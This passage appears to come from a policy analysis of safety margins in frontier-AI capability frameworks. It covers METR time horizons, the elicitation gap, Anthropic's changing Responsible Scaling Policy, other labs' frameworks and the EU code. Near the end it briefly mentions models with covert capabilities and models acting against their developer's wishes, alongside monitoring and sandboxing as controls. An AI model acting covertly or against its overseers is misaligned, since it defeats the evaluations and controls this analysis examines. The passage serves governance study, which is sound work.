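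A working week is roughly 40 times METR's one-hour bound. Even allowing for the change in definition, a model with that horizon fails the one-hour test without any safety margin added, so the bound is useful only for much weaker models. Faisal also reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon of leading models grows by a factor of 4.2, the largest in the worked example, in seven and a half months. Most of that growth presumably comes from new models, which evaluators can test as they appear, whereas the margin is for gains in a model they have already tested.

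Long horizons are also much harder to measure. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, describes even the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve most of its tasks. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but most of their human times are also estimates.

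The elicitation gap is hard to measure on a saturated test. An agent that already solves nearly every task can't gain many points from a better scaffold, however much the scaffold helps on harder tasks. A small gain near the top of a test is therefore poor evidence that a small safety margin is enough.

Some evidence suggests that the horizons overstate what models can do in ordinary work. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written code changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Faisal also relays calculations that the writer and investor Ramez Naam made from internal company data. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. These figures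 don't bring the models back under the one-hour bound, because METR defined that bound for tidy test tasks and a score averaged over successes and failures.

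## How company frameworks and their critics have treated the margin, 2023 to 2026

A developer that uses capability thresholds has to decide how close a model may come to one before it must add stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first company policy on this in September 2023 and set a numerical margin. It dropped the number in October 2024 because it had no reliable way to measure the margin.

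### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive unaided. Anthropic committed to pause training if a model approached ASL-3 before the safeguards for that level were ready.

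The definition of ASL-3 already allowed for some later gains. A model qualified if it had a dangerous ability immediately or would gain one from post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. All five example techniques from Davidson and colleagues' survey have one-time costs below that limit. But the rule applied only to techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, so the buffer had to cover gains from any invented later.

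Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute. It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase, using tests that would trigger while the model was still a factor of six below the level Anthropic considered dangerous. The buffer had to be larger than the testing interval because the effective compute of a model that narrowly avoided the trigger could grow almost fourfold before the next test, and training would continue during that test.

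The buffer therefore served mainly to stop training from overshooting. After fourfold growth, only a factor of 1.5 was left for better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Anthropic also tested every three months to catch such improvements. Whether 1.5 was enough depends on how fast the improvements accumulate. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives an informal estimate of 3 times per year, while Lifland and colleagues' central guess was 10 times. The table multiplies fourfold growth in training by the gains from enhancements that would accumulate between tests. The buffer is large enough if the result is below 6.

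| Assumed gain from enhancements | Total growth with tests every 3 months | Total growth with tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times per year | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 10 times per year | 7.1 | 12.6 |

The table illustrates the worst case, and both rates are guesses. It may count some gains twice, because effective compute in principle included better fine-tuning. However, Anthropic planned to track effective compute with measures such as how well a model predicts text, which would not detect a better scaffold. Anthropic itself estimated that the buffer was just large enough with tests every three months and slightly too small with tests every six months.

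In Anthropic's autonomy tests, a task counted as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, since someone could probably raise a 10% success rate easily. Anthropic implemented the buffer by setting the warning threshold at half the tasks passed, but did not explain why that should correspond to a sixfold gap in effective compute.

The policy also covered cases where the margin was too small. If a deployed model proved more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that the margin would make complete withdrawals rare.

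### From a number to a burden of proof

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and listed where the company had fallen short. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not make "confident buffer predictions" with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as chain of thought or best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the best one counts. Anthropic thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

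Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect the same day, dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure. Anthropic explained in the changelog that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to set an exact buffer size. It also extended the interval for retesting from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over the quality of the tests.

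METR's experiment supports Anthropic's view of the state of the science, since its data are consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points. But uncertainty about the size of a margin is usually a reason to make it larger, and a company that removes the number still needs a margin.

Anthropic dropped its numerical margin. Version 2.2 of its framework instead required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic also left a margin for the possibility that a customer would modify the model through the company's own fine-tuning products, or that someone would steal it in the months after the test. It said these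 effects were very difficult to estimate.

To make its case, the company had to test versions of the model without safety training and give its researchers resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. It also had to informally forecast how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round of testing. If it could not make the case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

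Anthropic's margin has no specified width. The less the company can rule out, the earlier it applies the stronger safeguards. It activated ASL-3 safeguards for some models in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) described cases in which a model had clearly approached a threshold but nobody could tell whether the model had passed it, and said the company had applied the safeguards as a precaution.

One difficulty with the rule is that what counts as "surprising" depends on what a person already expects. A tenfold gain in a year would not have surprised Lifland and colleagues, but it might have surprised someone who had read only METR's experiment. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision.

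Anthropic measured the six months between tests in calendar time because it had no metric for post-training improvements. The interval therefore stayed the same even if there was a breakthrough in elicitation during that time.

### Risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and amended it four times by July. Outside its changelog, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no numerical buffer, headroom for later enhancements, forecast of elicitation gains or six-month retest. The changelog entries for the four amendments do not mention removing any of these, so the rewrite probably removed them.

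Some of their functions survive in another form. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses whether the benefits of all its publicly deployed models justify their risks. The company must therefore re-examine older models, although its policy doesn't explicitly require new tests each time. Anthropic also now recommends that, for the more dangerous capabilities, all developers argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen and modified weights. It does not promise to follow all its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

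Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite: thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards planned for the higher levels. It gave no specific reason for dropping the headroom for enhancements.

Its account of biological risk suggests one, however. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. The tests don't establish that the risk is high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial is finished, more powerful models are available. A margin below a threshold is of little use when nobody can show that the model is below the threshold, so the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

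The elicitation gap remains a problem where Anthropic still argues that its models are safe because they lack certain capabilities. One of the main claims in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes, or might change suddenly with scale.

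The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Under version 3.4, the commitments to delay depend on where competitors stand. They apply, for example, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

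### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI

Google DeepMind also began with numerical testing intervals. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 2.0, from February 2025, described the company's early-warning tests in terms of an "alert threshold", the point at which a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. The company tries to give the model suitable scaffolding during these tests. If progress is so fast that the "safety buffer is no longer adequate", it may test more often or move the alert threshold.

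This rule specifies the buffer's purpose, which is to cover the time until the next test, but not its size. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), calls the April update an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. That criticism applies especially to the buffer, because outsiders have no figure to check.

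Microsoft's framework of February 2025 relies on scheduled reassessment, at least every six months. It also calls for evaluators to extrapolate from their own elicitation effort to the resources of the relevant attackers, much as Anthropic's version 2.2 did.

OpenAI's 2025 framework combined automated tests that the company could run often with slower "deep dives", which *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) summarises as red-teaming and consultation with experts. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's Astra model had come near the threshold for "Critical" cyber capability, and that the company was rewriting the framework.

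On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold. "With the right tools and access", the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

The wording matters for elicitation because OpenAI was judging the model together with its tools. The order of events also shows why a margin is useful. OpenAI first thought Astra might be Critical and confirmed it only after more testing. A developer that waits for confirmation before strengthening its safeguards leaves the weaker ones in place during that testing.

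OpenAI has since put more emphasis on written arguments for safety and on controlling the model in use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says a framework to codify them is in progress. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes layers of protection, including sandboxes during research, close monitoring of internal use, and safeguards against misuse after release.

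### The European code and SaferAI's scores

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for capability gains after the assessment, evaluations that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around.

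The code also requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what the relevant attackers could do. It suggests adjusting the scaffolding, tools and computation per answer, and fine-tuning the model. It sets no figure for the margin, so companies face the same problem that led Anthropic to drop its own.

Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy. It may therefore apply a margin in Europe even though version 3.4 doesn't include one.

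SaferAI, the group for which Lifland and colleagues wrote their forecast, scored twelve company frameworks in 2025. None scored above 35% overall. One criterion was how a company factors post-training enhancements into its assessments. Two companies got the highest score on it, 50%, and six got 0%. SaferAI also wanted companies to explain how their allowance for these enhancements depends on the type of model. Reasoning models gain more from extra computation per answer, so an attacker with a large budget can get more capability out of them.

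These scores are based on documents, and a company's practice can be better or worse than its document. Anthropic's first policy included an explicit buffer, but its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI went well beyond a written commitment by fine-tuning them to be as dangerous as possible. Still, outsiders can hold a company only to what it has published, and half the frameworks contained nothing on this point. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which removed the language on enhancements.

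### Arguments about the alternatives

The case against a fixed margin is that nobody can justify its size. Anthropic's experience supports this, as does Fithian's finding that the same factor can mean very different things at different task lengths. A supporter can reply that a company without a stated margin still has one in practice, which is whatever its executives consider sufficient at the time. A published margin may be wrong, but outsiders can criticise it, and Anthropic had to report that it had missed its own.

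Evaluators could instead try to outdo the attackers. They can fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and spend more on each attempt than a criminal group could afford. A 2024 template for safety cases on cyberattacks, by Goemans and colleagues, makes this easier to check because the developer states its test settings. A reader can then see whether an attacker would have had better tools than the evaluators.

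However, this advantage does not last if someone steals the weights. It is also unclear how much elicitation is enough, as Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2025. METR's yardstick of a month's fruitless work is only a partial answer.

Conservative thresholds let companies avoid predicting particular techniques. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could establish that a model was below both of its thresholds for automated AI research by showing that it fell short of an easier checkpoint, a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Models soon pass easy tests, however. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower research threshold, but said that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, already above the checkpoint's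 range.

A company whose model triggers an early-warning test can adopt stronger safeguards or decide that the test was too sensitive. In 2023, Anthropic allowed for both. If analysis showed that a test had created a buffer larger than sixfold and the model was not close to being dangerous, Anthropic would build new tests. This is reasonable if the analysis is right, but it also gives a company under commercial pressure a way to continue without stronger safeguards.

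The consequences of a false alarm depend on which safeguards it triggers. Anthropic found that it could implement ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, so it could apply them early. It thinks the safeguards it had outlined for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. An early alarm at those levels could mean stopping work altogether, so conservative thresholds are hardest to keep at the levels where mistakes would be most dangerous.

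That leaves forecasting and continued monitoring. Forecasts would be the natural basis for a margin, but Anthropic called its own forecasts informal and hoped to improve them enough to rely on them for decisions about risk. Davidson and colleagues had suggested continued monitoring for models whose weights stay with the developer. Monitoring doesn't depend on a forecast, but it can require a lot of computation. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computation.

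METR has also argued that testing before release is not enough. In a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, it pointed out that a model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may act against the company's wishes. METR therefore wanted developers to assess dangerous abilities earlier, during training and before internal use, and to be more open about their unreleased models. A safety margin that a company applies only when deciding whether to release a model would come too late for these risks.
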